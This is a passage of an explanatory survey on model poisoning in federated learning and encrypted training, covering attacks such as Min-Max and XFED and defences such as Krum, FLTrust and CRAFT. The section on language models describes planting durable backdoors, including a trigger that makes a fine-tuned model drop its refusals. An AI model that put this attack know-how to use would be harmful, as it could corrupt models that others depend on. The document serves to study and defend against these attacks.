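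Min-Max requires the attackers to know the honest updates, or to have enough compromised clients to estimate them. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report that their attacks reduced accuracy 1.5 to 60 times as much as earlier ones. But *FedReview* (2024) found Min-Max ineffective in practical federated learning, even when the coordinator had no defence. Earlier tests had mostly used single gradients or short local training. *FedReview* explains that when clients train for longer between rounds, the permitted shift is too small to cancel the progress in the honest updates. Similarly, in the hospital example, a cheat whose update has to stay above 0.92 can barely slow a weight that is rising by 1.00.

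*PoisonedFL* (2024) points out that these attacks coordinate the false updates within a round but not from one round to the next. If the direction of the false updates keeps changing, later updates may undo some of the effect of earlier ones.

### Attackers who do not coordinate

Attacks such as Min-Max rely on malicious clients sharing information and agreeing on what to send. Mouri and colleagues doubt that this is practical on phones. According to earlier work, a successful attack needs about 20 per cent of clients, or 200,000 devices in a federation of a million. Keeping that many infected devices in contact would be expensive and easy to detect. Some attacks use fake clients instead, but identity checks could expose them.

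In XFED, the attackers don't communicate with each other. Each one trains honestly and then pushes its result in the opposite direction. It calculates how far to push each weight by taking the weight's typical movement in earlier rounds of the shared model and adding four times its typical variation. This requires only the attacker's own data and the models the coordinator has already sent it. Mouri and colleagues imagine malware that installs the same program on every device, so the attacks still have a common purpose.

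The shared model's past movement is not always a good guide to which updates will look normal. In the example round, the shared weight moves by 1.00, while the honest updates differ by at most 0.16, so a malicious participant who used 1.00 as the margin would stand out. Mouri and colleagues expect the movement and the differences between honest updates to become comparable only after enough rounds.

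XFED was tested on six datasets with 20 per cent of clients malicious. The table shows how many percentage points the stronger of its two versions lowered accuracy by on three of those datasets. The first two tests simulated federations of institutions. The third had 50,000 clients, of which the coordinator picked 500 per round.

| Defence | Handwritten digits | Colour photographs | Handwritten letters and digits, 50,000 clients |
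|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 81.4 | 76.5 | 60.9 |
| Median | 12.2 | 26.1 | 14.4 |
| Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum | 12.5 | 21.9 | 15.6 |
| FLAME, designed against backdoors | 79.2 | 67.5 | 68.0 |
| FLTrust, which uses trusted data | 7.4 | 8.8 | 1.8 |

Under plain averaging, accuracy on photographs fell to 10 per cent, the same as guessing among ten categories. FLTrust was the only defence that largely worked on every dataset. It compares each update with one the coordinator computes from its own small dataset, but the hospitals' coordinator may not have such a dataset.

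Mouri and colleagues also varied the share of malicious clients from 1 to 30 per cent in tests on handwritten digits. The damage generally grew with the share. XFED broke five of the defences, including FLAME, with 5 per cent of clients malicious, while the other attacks they tested needed 20 per cent to be as effective. Most of the tests used fairly small models and data distributed evenly among clients. On a dataset of customer transactions, XFED remained effective when clients' data differed more, although the measured damage shrank because the model was less accurate to begin with.

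These attacks make different demands on what a malicious participant knows:

| Attack | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|
| Model replacement | The current model and how much averaging shrinks an update, plus the coordinator's detector if there is one to evade |
| A little is enough | The mean and spread of honest updates, which it can estimate from a representative group of participants |
| Min-Max | The honest updates, or a sample from compromised clients |
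| XFED | Its own data and the shared models from past rounds |

### Backdoors in language models after the attacker leaves

Participants can also fine-tune a language model together. A malicious participant could give the model a backdoor, training it to produce a certain answer whenever a trigger phrase appears. *FedGraph* (October 2026) still described the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning as underexplored.

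*BackFed* (2025) measured how long such backdoors last in two small language models. ALBERT judged whether short messages were positive or negative, and an older type of network learned from Reddit posts. The attackers controlled 10 per cent of the clients and used model replacement for 200 rounds, then stopped while honest training continued for another 200. The backdoors worked more than 95 per cent of the time, both during the attack and until the end of the test. In the Reddit model, their success rate fell by less than one percentage point over the last 50 rounds. The models' performance on their main tasks hardly changed.

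Other backdoors fade much faster, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a backdoor requires one weight to move by 0.5, and a malicious hospital trains its own copy all the way there in every round without scaling its update. Each of the nine honest hospitals pulls the weight back by a fraction $c$ of the distance it has moved. The shared weight then settles at a distance of

$$\frac{0.5}{1 + 9c}$$

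If the honest hospitals' data never affect this weight, $c$ is zero and the shared model eventually acquires the whole backdoor. At $c = 0.1$, the weight moves only about 0.26. After the cheating participant leaves, the remaining distance shrinks by the fraction $c$ each round. It halves in about 7 rounds at $c = 0.1$, but takes about 690 rounds to halve at $c = 0.001$.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed this pattern in their word-prediction model. About 94 per cent of its weights represented individual words, and participants changed only the weights of words that appeared in their own texts. Backdoors with unusual trigger sentences therefore lasted longer than those with common ones. Even a backdoor that faded relatively quickly worked for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors added late in training also lasted longer, because honest participants' updates are large early on and overwrite the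 backdoor, but later mostly cancel each other out.

Attackers can design backdoors to last. In a test with no defence, three malicious clients using *SPA* (2025) attacked for 100 rounds, and the backdoor still worked over 90 per cent of the time more than 900 rounds later. Most of the older attacks tested for comparison faded quickly. SPA ties the trigger to features that the model already associates with the attacker's desired answer, so later honest training is less likely to remove it.

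*STAIN-FL* (2026), which studies surveillance systems, found that a backdoor can last longer when the attack is less aggressive. When attackers had poisoned the model continuously, the backdoor's success rate settled below 25 per cent within 53 rounds of their leaving. It took 250 rounds when they had attacked only occasionally and built up the backdoor gradually. The success rate of one such backdoor never settled below 20 per cent in the 919 rounds that followed. A coordinator therefore can't count on honest training to clean a model within a few rounds of expelling an attacker.

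### How small a participant can matter

Under plain averaging, even a very small participant can distort the model by scaling up its update. One hospital in ten has to multiply its update by 10, and one phone among 1,000 has to multiply by 1,000. A limit on the size of updates restricts this scaling. If a cheating hospital has to stay between 0.92 and 1.08, it can move the average by at most 0.008 in the example round, and a phone among 1,000 could move it by only 0.00008. A participant that small would have to attack repeatedly or target weights that honest training rarely changes.

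*DOPA* (2025) suggests that one malicious client can plant a backdoor despite some defences. The backdoor worked almost every time throughout 2,000 rounds when the coordinator used the defences FoolsGold or RFA. Against trimmed mean, it remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds.

A very small contributor can also poison a model in ordinary centralised training, where one organisation trains the model on a single collection of data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many false documents this takes. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that a backdoored model would write normally until the trigger appeared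 in its input and then produce gibberish.

The experiments covered 72 models. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. An attacker might therefore need a roughly fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the data.

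Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined how well the backdoor worked, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

This number does not carry over directly to federated learning. In centralised training, every step on a poisoned document changes the one model everybody will use. If one hospital in ten holds the documents, its copy of the model may learn the backdoor completely, but averaging passes on only a tenth of the change, and honest training at the other hospitals may remove some of it before the next round. When the participants are phones, the coordinator may never pick the one that holds the documents.

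Spreading the documents over many clients would not exactly reproduce the centralised case either. Souly and colleagues found that the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when many of them were packed into the same training step. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. Clients in the same round train separately from the same starting model, and the coordinator merges their changes into one update, so the shared model may go through fewer successive poisoned steps.

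However, a malicious client might need fewer than 250 documents, because it has options that someone who plants documents on the web lacks. It can train on the same documents in every round it joins, scale up the resulting update, and check whether the backdoor works in the next shared model.

It is also uncertain how long the backdoors would last in a finished product. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the additional training that turns a language model into a safe assistant. More complex behavior, such as giving wrong medical advice in particular cases, might also take more documents to implant than producing gibberish or switching languages.

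Some evidence suggests that poisoned examples scattered across a federation can plant a backdoor even if every client is honest. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites a study by Zhao and colleagues, separate from the EmbTracker paper, in which clients jointly trained language models to follow instructions. Poisoned examples among honest clients' records made up less than 10 per cent of the data, yet the backdoors worked more than 85 per cent of the time. Existing defences look for malicious clients, so they missed the attack. The result is given as a share of the data rather than a number of documents, so it doesn't show whether a few hundred poisoned documents would be enough in a large federation.

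## Aggregation rules that limit false updates

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits how far a minority of participants can move the result. Most of these rules need no extra data and don't require the coordinator to decide who is cheating. However, they can't distinguish a false update from an honest one with the same values.

### Median, trimmed mean and clipping

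To compute the coordinate-wise median, the coordinator sorts the numbers it received for each weight and takes the middle one, or the average of the two middle ones if the count is even. Because it treats each weight separately, the result can combine values from many participants. To compute the trimmed mean, the coordinator also sorts the numbers for each weight, but drops a fixed count from each end and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*.

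When one of ten hospitals sends −9 instead of 1.00, the plain average drops to 0. The median is 0.99, halfway between the two middle values, 0.98 and 1.00. The trimmed mean, which discards the lowest and highest values (−9 and 1.08), is also 0.99. Both results are within 0.01 of the nine honest hospitals' average of 1.00, and neither would change if the dishonest hospital sent −9,000.

A smaller lie does more harm. Suppose the hospitals at 0.92 and 1.08 and one of those at 1.00 all send 0.94. The seven honest hospitals still average 1.00. The plain average is 0.982, but the median and the mean trimmed by three at each end are both 0.97. The robust rules are further off because they leave out how far the high honest numbers lie above the middle, which partly offsets the false numbers in the plain average.

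Trimming less would reduce this error. Trimming one number from each end gives a mean of 0.978, but this would fail if the three cheats sent −9, because two of the false numbers would remain in the average. The coordinator has to trim at least as many numbers from each end as there are cheats, and it usually doesn't know how many there are.

Norm clipping keeps the average but limits the length of each update, measured over all its weights together. If the limit is $C$, the coordinator replaces each update by

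$$\Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right)$$

Clipping shortens a long update without changing its direction. With a limit of 1.1 in the one-weight example, −9 becomes −1.1 and the average is 0.79. The three false values of 0.94 are below the limit, so clipping doesn't affect them. The limit also has to be lowered as honest updates get smaller during training. Late in training, when honest updates lie between −0.08 and 0.08, a limit of 1.1 would let one hospital move the average by 0.11, which is more than any honest update.

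### Krum and its neighbours

The median can combine values from different participants into an update that none of them sent. Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, instead selects one whole update that lies close to many others.

A simpler rule would choose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluding hospitals can defeat it. Suppose the two that would have sent 1.00 send −89 and −9 instead. The other eight numbers add up to 8, so the average of all ten is exactly −9. The average always has the smallest total squared distance, so the rule picks −9.

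Krum prevents this by ignoring distant updates. For $n$ participants, of whom at most $f$ are malicious, the coordinator works as follows:

1. It calculates the distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it finds the $n-f-2$ nearest others and adds up their squared distances. The sum is the update's score.
3. It adopts the update with the lowest score. If there is a tie, it takes the participant with the lowest number.

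Blanchard and colleagues require $2f+2<n$. Even if all the malicious updates are among an update's nearest neighbours, at least $n-2f-2$ of those neighbours are honest, and the condition ensures that this number is at least one. With ten hospitals, the rule can therefore tolerate up to three cheats.

With one cheat sending −9, Krum scores each hospital by adding up the squared distances from its update to the seven nearest others. The updates 0.98, 1.00 and 1.02 tie for the lowest score at 0.0176, while −9 scores about 697. If the hospitals are numbered from the lowest honest update to the highest, Krum picks 0.98. When three cheats send 0.94, Krum counts only the five nearest neighbours. The updates 0.94 and 0.96 then tie, and Krum picks the first hospital, which is one of the cheats.

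| Rule | One hospital sends −9 | Three hospitals send 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | 0.982 |
| Clipping at 1.1 | 0.79 | 0.982 |
| Median | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Krum | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Krum selects one participant's update each round, so an attacker it selects determines the whole round and doesn't have to counteract averaging with other updates. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) tested this with ten participants, one of them malicious. The attacker only had to double its update, and Krum chose it in 26 of 40 steps. The model learned the error the attacker wanted and still performed well otherwise.

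The proof for Krum also assumes that honest updates agree closely. If one participant in ten cheats, the honest updates' typical distance from the true gradient (the direction in which the error changes fastest) must be less than about a fifth of the gradient's length. If three cheat, it must be less than about a ninth. The hospitals' updates meet this condition while they average 1.00 and differ by about 0.05. Near the end of training, their average approaches zero, and the condition fails even if everyone is honest.

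Robust rules also discard honest updates when nobody is attacking. In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an image model with 20 honest clients. Plain averaging reached 82.0 per cent accuracy on colour photographs, the trimmed mean 81.2, Krum 73.5 and the median 62.1.

### Comparing updates with trusted data

FLTrust doesn't need to assume that most participants are honest, because the coordinator has its own small, clean dataset. In each round it trains on these data to get a trusted update $\Delta_0$. It then gives each client a weight based on the cosine of the angle between the client's update and its own:

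$$\tau_k = \max\big(0, \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0)\big)$$

An update in the same direction as $\Delta_0$ gets a weight of 1, and one at a right angle or pointing the other way gets 0. The coordinator scales every client's update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and takes the weighted average.

An update to a single weight can only point up or down, so a useful example needs a model with at least two weights. Suppose the trusted update is (1, 0). A hospital for adults sends (0.8, 0.6) and gets a trust score of 0.8. A hospital that sends (−9, 0) gets 0. But a cheat that sends (0.8, −0.6) also gets 0.8 and cancels the adult hospital's contribution to the second weight. An honest children's hospital that sends (0.28, 0.96) gets only 0.28. If the coordinator's small dataset contains no children, the rule gives the cheat more influence than the children's hospital.

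Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness. With 10 per cent of clients malicious, FLTrust kept 80.1 per cent accuracy on photographs against UA-FedRec, an attack first designed for news recommendation. It kept only 56.5 per cent against *A Little Is Enough* and 53.4 per cent against Min-Max, two attacks whose updates stay close to honest ones. Mouri and colleagues also object that a coordinator with its own data breaks a basic principle of federated learning. That objection is weaker if the data never belonged to a client.

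### Why some error always remains

If all participants draw their records from the same population, robust rules can come close to the best possible result. Yin and colleagues showed that, for a well-behaved class of problems, no method can reduce the error in the learned weights below roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\left(\alpha + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of records each participant holds, $n$ is the number of participants and $\alpha$ is the malicious share. Ignoring constant factors, the two terms in brackets are 0.1 and 0.32 for ten hospitals, one of them malicious. For 10,000 participants with the same malicious share, they are 0.1 and 0.01, so malicious participants cause most of the error and recruiting more participants hardly helps. The trimmed mean's error scales with $N$, $n$ and $\alpha$ in the same way as this limit, and so does the median's if each participant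 has at least about as many records as there are participants.

In this formula, more records per participant make the whole error smaller, but that is no longer true when honest participants have different kinds of data. Suppose nine hospitals send 1.00, one sends 2.00, and the coordinator knows that exactly one of the ten is a cheat. If the cheat sent 2.00, the honest average is 1.00. If the 2.00 came from an honest children's hospital and the cheat is among the other nine, the honest average is 1.11. The coordinator sees the same ten numbers in both cases and must give the same answer, so in one case it will be wrong by at least 0.056.

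In general, if $f$ of $n$ participants are malicious and honest participants can differ by $D$, this argument gives an unavoidable error of at least

$$\frac{fD}{2(n-f)}$$

With three cheats and the same difference it is 0.21. Collecting more records doesn't help, because the children's hospital would still honestly send 2.00.

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) measures a rule by a constant $\kappa$. The squared difference between the rule's output and the honest average can be at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. The guarantee for a slightly altered Krum is $\kappa = 6(1 + f/(n-2f))$, which is 6.75 for one cheat among ten and 10.5 for three. The example with nine equal hospitals gives a lower limit for $\kappa$. If the nine are honest, their variance is zero and the rule must return exactly 1.00. If one of them is the cheat and the tenth is honest, 1.00 is 0.11 too low, and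 the squared error is one eighth of the honest variance. No rule can therefore guarantee a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, which is 0.125 for one cheat and 0.75 for three. Krum's guarantee is far above this limit, although its error in practice may be smaller than the guarantee allows.

Rules that treat every weight separately also let small errors add up. An error of 0.03 in each of a million weights produces an overall error vector of length 30. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that, under weak assumptions about the honest updates, the error of the median and trimmed mean grows with the square root of the number of weights. The best methods avoid this factor, which is 1,000 for a million weights. Yin and colleagues got better results for the median and trimmed mean by assuming that the updates are not too lopsided.

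Chance differences between honest updates can do similar harm. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. Two malicious participants send −4 and −2, making the median −0.1. An honest participant sent that value, but it moves the weight in the wrong direction. The same paper shows that Krum can choose a false update equal to a small negative multiple of the honest average. When honest updates differ widely, an update near zero is closer to its neighbours than most honest updates are to theirs.

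### Mixing neighbours and using momentum

*Fixing by Mixing* uses nearest-neighbour mixing to reduce the harm from differences in participants' data. Before applying a robust rule, the coordinator replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, including the update itself.

Suppose five hospitals for adults send 1.00, four for children send 2.00 and a cheat sends −9. The honest average is about 1.44, but the median is 1.00, as if the children's hospitals had sent nothing. Mixing replaces each number with the average of the nine numbers nearest to it, including itself. For each honest hospital, those nine are the honest numbers, so all nine hospitals get 1.44, while the false number becomes 0.22. The median is now 1.44, the same as the honest average. If the cheat sends 1.00 instead of −9, the median is 1.00 without mixing and 1.33 with it.

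Mixing helps here because it makes the honest updates more alike without discarding the smaller group. An unusual hospital can still be mistaken for a dishonest one, however. Mixing also doesn't improve every case. When three of the original ten hospitals send 0.94, it lowers the median from 0.97 to about 0.96.

Momentum deals with the chance differences. Each participant computes its gradient on a random batch of records, so the result varies from round to round. With momentum, it sends a running average of its gradients $g_t$:

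$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta) g_t$$

At $\beta = 0.9$, each new gradient makes up a tenth of the running average. If the random errors in different rounds are independent, averaging eventually reduces their standard deviation to $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$ of its original size, or about 23 per cent. This narrows the natural spread of honest updates, leaving less room for attacks that hide within it.

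This also tightens the guarantees. According to *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), the update chosen by a variant of Krum can't be further from any honest update than

$$1 + \sqrt{\frac{n-f}{n-2f}}$$

times the largest distance between two honest ones. For ten hospitals with three cheats, this factor is about 2.3. Momentum doesn't change the factor, but it shrinks the distance that the factor multiplies.

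Momentum doesn't reduce lasting differences between hospitals, since a children's hospital has the same unusual patients in every round. It also requires participants to take part regularly, because a phone that the coordinator picks only once has no earlier gradients to average.

### How large a malicious share to expect

Experiments on robust aggregation often assume that a tenth or more of the participants are malicious. In 2022, Shejwalkar, who helped design the Min-Max attack, and colleagues argued that production systems have a far smaller share of malicious participants and that simple defences are enough to protect them.

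If one in every 1,000 phones is malicious and there are ten million phones, the attacker controls 10,000 of them, but only about one takes part in a round of 1,000. With clipping, that phone can hardly move the average, so infecting 10,000 phones would do little to help an attacker ruin the model. A backdoor built up over many rounds is harder to rule out.

Mouri and colleagues agree that such an attack is hard to coordinate, partly because phones join and leave unpredictably. They also call collusion among institutions unrealistic, because an outsider would have to break into several well-protected networks. But XFED, which needs no coordination, broke five defences in their digit tests with only 5 per cent of clients malicious.

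This overlooks a hospital that is itself dishonest. In a federation of ten, one such hospital makes up 10 per cent of the members, and it doesn't need to break into anything. The malicious share was also 10 per cent in the test where Krum chose the malicious member's update in 26 of 40 steps. Clipping is also less effective in a federation this small. In the example round, one hospital could still lower the average from 1.00 to 0.79.

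A few malicious clients can sharply reduce accuracy in a small federation. In recent tests by Zhang and colleagues, two of the 20 clients used the attack from *A Little Is Enough* on the photograph task. Accuracy fell from 82.0 per cent to 37.1 per cent with plain averaging and to 31.9 per cent with the median, but Krum still reached 73.3 per cent. However, the clients sent a gradient after every batch of data. *FedReview* found that at least one other attack, Min-Max, becomes much less effective when clients train longer between rounds, as hospitals probably would to reduce communication. These figures may therefore overstate the danger to a real federation.

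In *GShield*, Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) tested a weaker attacker that only falsifies labels. They used 50 clients, 25 of which took part in each round, and measured recall, the share of examples in the attacked category that the model recognised. On a dataset of network traffic with 5 per cent of clients malicious, recall was 36 per cent with Krum and 15 per cent with the trimmed mean. With 10 per cent malicious, recall rose to 60 per cent with Krum and 76 per cent with the trimmed mean. More attackers should not do less harm, so other factors, such as which clients were malicious, may have affected these results.

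The 2022 argument is therefore convincing for general damage to large device federations that can keep out fake clients. It doesn't apply to hospitals, which are protected more by contracts and audits than by their numbers.

### Three recent defences

Three defences from 2025 and 2026 look for other signs that an update is false. Zhang and colleagues proposed EnCAgg, Sameera and colleagues proposed GShield, and Shome and Eiers (2026) proposed CRAFT in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*.

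| Defence | What it relies on | Attacks in the tests | Did the attacker adapt to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCAgg | At least two clients known to be honest | UA-FedRec, A Little Is Enough, Min-Max | Yes, in one test |
| GShield | No attackers in the first rounds | False labels | No |
| CRAFT | An honest majority with similar data | Six kinds of model poisoning | Only by changing the strength of one attack |

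EnCAgg reduces each update to two numbers, its position along the two directions in which the updates differ most. It groups updates that lie close together, using the distances between known honest clients to decide what counts as close, and keeps the group that contains or lies nearest to these clients. Artificial points at the edge of the group help include honest but unusual updates. The coordinator then averages the original updates of the clients in the group with equal weight.

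When 60 per cent of clients were malicious and decided at random in each round whether to cheat, EnCAgg kept 80.4 to 81.5 per cent accuracy on photographs against all three attacks, while FLTrust fell to about 20 per cent against two of them. A rule that follows the majority could not achieve this. EnCAgg can only because the coordinator already knows some honest clients. If one of those clients turns dishonest, it can help to define what counts as normal.

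In the adaptive test, which apparently used handwritten digits, the attacker knew the rule and the honest updates. It kept its false updates close to the honest ones in the two directions that EnCAgg checks and changed them in the others. With 60 per cent of clients malicious, EnCAgg reached 94.7 per cent accuracy, about three points less than against the milder of the ordinary attacks on handwritten digits. This is a good result, but the attack was not very strong, since even plain averaging kept 95.5 per cent accuracy with 10 per cent of clients malicious. A better attack might do more damage, because the paper's bound on how far a false update can stray in the unchecked directions grows with the number of weights.

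GShield learns what honest updates look like during the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds. It compares the directions of clients' last-layer updates, splits the clients into two groups and treats the larger, denser group as honest. It then calculates the mean and standard deviation of that group's similarity scores. In later rounds, it rejects clients whose scores are too far from the mean.

On the network-traffic dataset, with a quarter of the clients malicious and five opening rounds, recall for the attacked category was 77 per cent with GShield and below 1 per cent with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME. On pictures of clothing the gap was much smaller, with 92 per cent for GShield and 81 to 89 per cent for the other methods. The clients had different mixes of data in these tests, which makes the results more relevant to hospitals. But an attacker could behave well at first, learn the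 normal range and later stay inside it. An attacker that is active from the first round would help to set that range.

CRAFT uses lossy compression, which makes an update smaller by discarding some detail. The coordinator compresses and decompresses each update itself and records five measurements, including how much the update changed and how far it shrank. Artificial updates can react differently from honest ones even when their original values look normal. CRAFT finds the smallest region, centred on one client, that contains the measurements of more than half the clients. A client at distance $d$ from the centre, measured in units of the region's radius, gets the trust weight

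$$\frac{1}{1+(2d)^4}$$

A client halfway to the edge gets a weight of 0.5, one at the edge gets about 0.06, and one at twice the edge's distance gets 0.004. The coordinator then takes a weighted median of the updates.

Shome and Eiers tested CRAFT with 25 clients, nine of them malicious. All 25 clients' data came from the same distribution. The table gives the accuracy on colour photographs in ten categories, where guessing would score 10 per cent. In the reversal attack, the malicious clients send the average honest update multiplied by −10. DnC, a defence by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, looks for a direction in which some updates stand out and removes those updates, but the coordinator has to specify the expected number of malicious clients.

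| Rule | A Little Is Enough | Reversal | Min-Max | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 52.3 | 10.0 | 19.4 | 10.0 |
| Median | 34.8 | 14.0 | 10.9 | 13.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 40.5 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 10.0 |
| Krum | 23.7 | 48.0 | 17.7 | 57.4 |
| DnC | 57.3 | 51.3 | 58.8 | 54.3 |
| CRAFT | 58.8 | 54.1 | 57.8 | 56.7 |

Krum was the best rule against one attack and the worst against another, so a coordinator that doesn't know which attack to expect can't safely rely on it. Plain averaging beat the median against the small shifts of *A Little Is Enough*, as it did in the hospital example. CRAFT was the most accurate rule in 7 of the 18 combinations of three datasets and six attacks, and within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the other 11. It raised the coordinator's processing time on the photograph task from 0.40 to 1.35 seconds per round.

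CRAFT became less selective when clients held different mixes of data, but the nine attackers never got more than 1.9 per cent of the total weight in these tests. In the adaptive test, the attacker tried different strengths of the reversal attack and used the one that did the most damage after CRAFT had assigned its weights. This made little difference to accuracy on photographs but lowered it more on pictures of clothing. The attacker could not redesign its update to compress like an honest one in this test, although that is the obvious way to attack this defence. Shome and Eiers also did not consider backdoors.

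### Excluding suspects and repairing the model

A defence that leaves a suspicious update out of one round does little harm if it is wrong. Expelling the participant is more serious, because an honest hospital loses the model and the others lose its data. Suppose a detector wrongly flags an honest participant in 1 per cent of rounds, independently each time. Over 100 rounds, the chance of at least one false alarm is

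$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

If the coordinator expels participants only after five alarms, the chance of expelling an honest one falls to about one in 300. But this assumes that alarms are independent, and those for a children's hospital would not be, since its data are unusual in every round. A malicious participant that knows the threshold can also attack in four rounds and then stop. The coordinator should therefore treat repeated alarms as a reason to audit the participant by checking the records or repeating the training.

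Shome and Eiers describe FLDetector, which looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent with their own earlier behaviour. It could avoid flagging a children's hospital whose updates are unusual in the same way each time. Like other defences based on past behaviour, it doesn't suit phones that take part anonymously.

Expelling a cheat stops new false updates but leaves the effect of the old ones in the model. The coordinator can't undo this by subtracting them, because the honest participants have been training on the altered model ever since. Suppose a cheat moved a weight by 0.5 and honest training has since undone half of that. The remaining error is 0.25. If the coordinator subtracts the original 0.5, the error becomes −0.25, which is just as large in the opposite direction.

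A safer method is to return to a model saved before the cheat's first update and repeat the training without the cheat. If the cheat joined in round 300 and the coordinator expels it in round 800, the others have to repeat 500 rounds, and if it took part from the beginning, they have to start again. A model with 100 million weights takes up about 400 megabytes, so saving a copy every 50 rounds of a 1,000-round run needs only about 8 gigabytes.

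The coordinator could save computing time by storing every participant's updates and recombining only the honest ones. Storing the updates from ten hospitals over 1,000 rounds takes about 4 terabytes. The result is only approximate, because the hospitals calculated those updates from models that the cheat had already influenced. They could send fresh updates every few rounds to correct the error, but this would use up some of the computing time saved.

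It is also hard to check whether an approximate repair has removed a backdoor, since an ordinary test set won't reveal one. Returning to a model from before the first false update removes the backdoor if the coordinator has correctly identified when the attack began and everyone who took part.

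## Cheating inside encrypted training

Robust aggregation rules compare participants' updates, but encryption hides those updates from the party that would compare them. It also hides the steps of the calculation. A dishonest participant can therefore alter its part of the calculation, or follow the protocol exactly but enter false data. Cryptographic checks can catch altered calculations almost every time, although they make training slower. False data are harder to catch because the protocol can run correctly on false inputs.

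### Altered shares and authentication tags

Suppose three servers hold the value 20 as the shares 50, 30 and 41, which add up to 121 and leave a remainder of 20 when divided by 101. If the third server adds 5 to its share and reports 46, the total is 126 and the servers get 25. The value rises by exactly the 5 that the third server added, even if that server has no access to the original value. The other two servers don't detect the change, because 46 looks as random as 41.

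An authentication tag lets the servers detect the change. Before the calculation, they create a secret key, say 7, and multiply the value by it to get a tag. The tag is 39, the remainder when 7 × 20 = 140 is divided by 101. The servers hold the key and the tag as shares too, so none of them knows either number. When they later open the value and get 25, the tag should be 74, the remainder from 7 × 25 = 175. It is still 39, so the check fails and the servers stop.

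The servers can check this without revealing the key. Each server multiplies its share of the key by 25, subtracts its share of the tag and commits to the result before any server reveals its own. The three results should add up to zero, but here they add up to 35. To pass, the cheating server needed to add exactly 7 × 5 = 35 to its share of the tag. Each possible key requires a different correction, so the server has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing the right one. With 64-bit keys, the chance is about 1 in 18 billion billion.

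Tags remain valid when the servers add values. The tags for 20 and 3 are 39 and 21, and their sum, 60, is the correct tag for 23. For multiplication, the servers prepare random numbers in advance, for example 8, 2 and their product 16, all as shares with tags. To multiply 20 by 3, they reveal only the differences 20 − 8 = 12 and 3 − 2 = 1, which tell them nothing about the original values. They then calculate the product from their shares:

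$$20 \times 3 = 16 + 12 \times 2 + 1 \times 8 + 12 \times 1 = 60$$

Each multiplication uses up one prepared set, and training needs an enormous number of them.

A failed check shows that somebody cheated but not who. Liu's *Collaborative attacks extend* describes a design in which tags also help to find the culprit. A receiver that disputes a share shows the tags to the other parties, who vote on whether the sender or the receiver lied. They then expel the party they blame and restart the calculation. This works only if most of the voters are honest.

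### Undetected errors in training

Cryptographers call a protocol actively secure if it holds against malicious participants, and passively secure if it holds only against semi-honest ones. Many systems for training under MPC are only passively secure, because this makes them faster. Their designers can argue that established companies won't cheat, since getting caught would damage their reputations.

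*Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) challenges this argument. In its setting, servers train a model on records from outside clients. One server is malicious and can add a number $\varepsilon$ of its choice to the result of a multiplication, so the servers get $xy + \varepsilon$ instead of $xy$. It must choose $\varepsilon$ without seeing $x$ or $y$. Nearly all passively secure protocols are vulnerable to this kind of error.

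A server can control parts of the training without being able to read them. Many systems compare two hidden numbers and store the answer as a hidden 0 or 1, which the server can flip. If it first adds a huge number to one side, the comparison will almost certainly come out the same way whatever the data are. Jagielski and colleagues worked out what such errors can do to several common activation functions, the steps in a model that turn a weighted sum into an output. They then combined the errors into three ways of manipulating the gradient:

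- Shifting adds a fixed amount to the gradient, much as a false update does in federated learning.
- Scaling makes one record count for far more than it should and pushes the model towards a chosen answer for that record.
- Zeroing removes most of a record's influence on the model.

A malicious client in federated learning can read the current weights before it sends a false update, but a malicious server in secure multiparty computation (MPC) can't. For logistic regression, Jagielski and colleagues had the attacker train a model on its own similar data and use it to work out how to shift the hidden weights. This doesn't work for neural networks, because two networks can do the same task with very different weights. The attacker instead overrode what one neuron had learned, so that it responded to the backdoor trigger.

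The experiments used pictures of clothing, shopping records, hospital records from Texas and census data. With logistic regression, backdoors worked almost every time, and accuracy fell by no more than 2.3 percentage points on average. Backdoors were also very successful with two-layer neural networks, and accuracy fell by at most 4 points.

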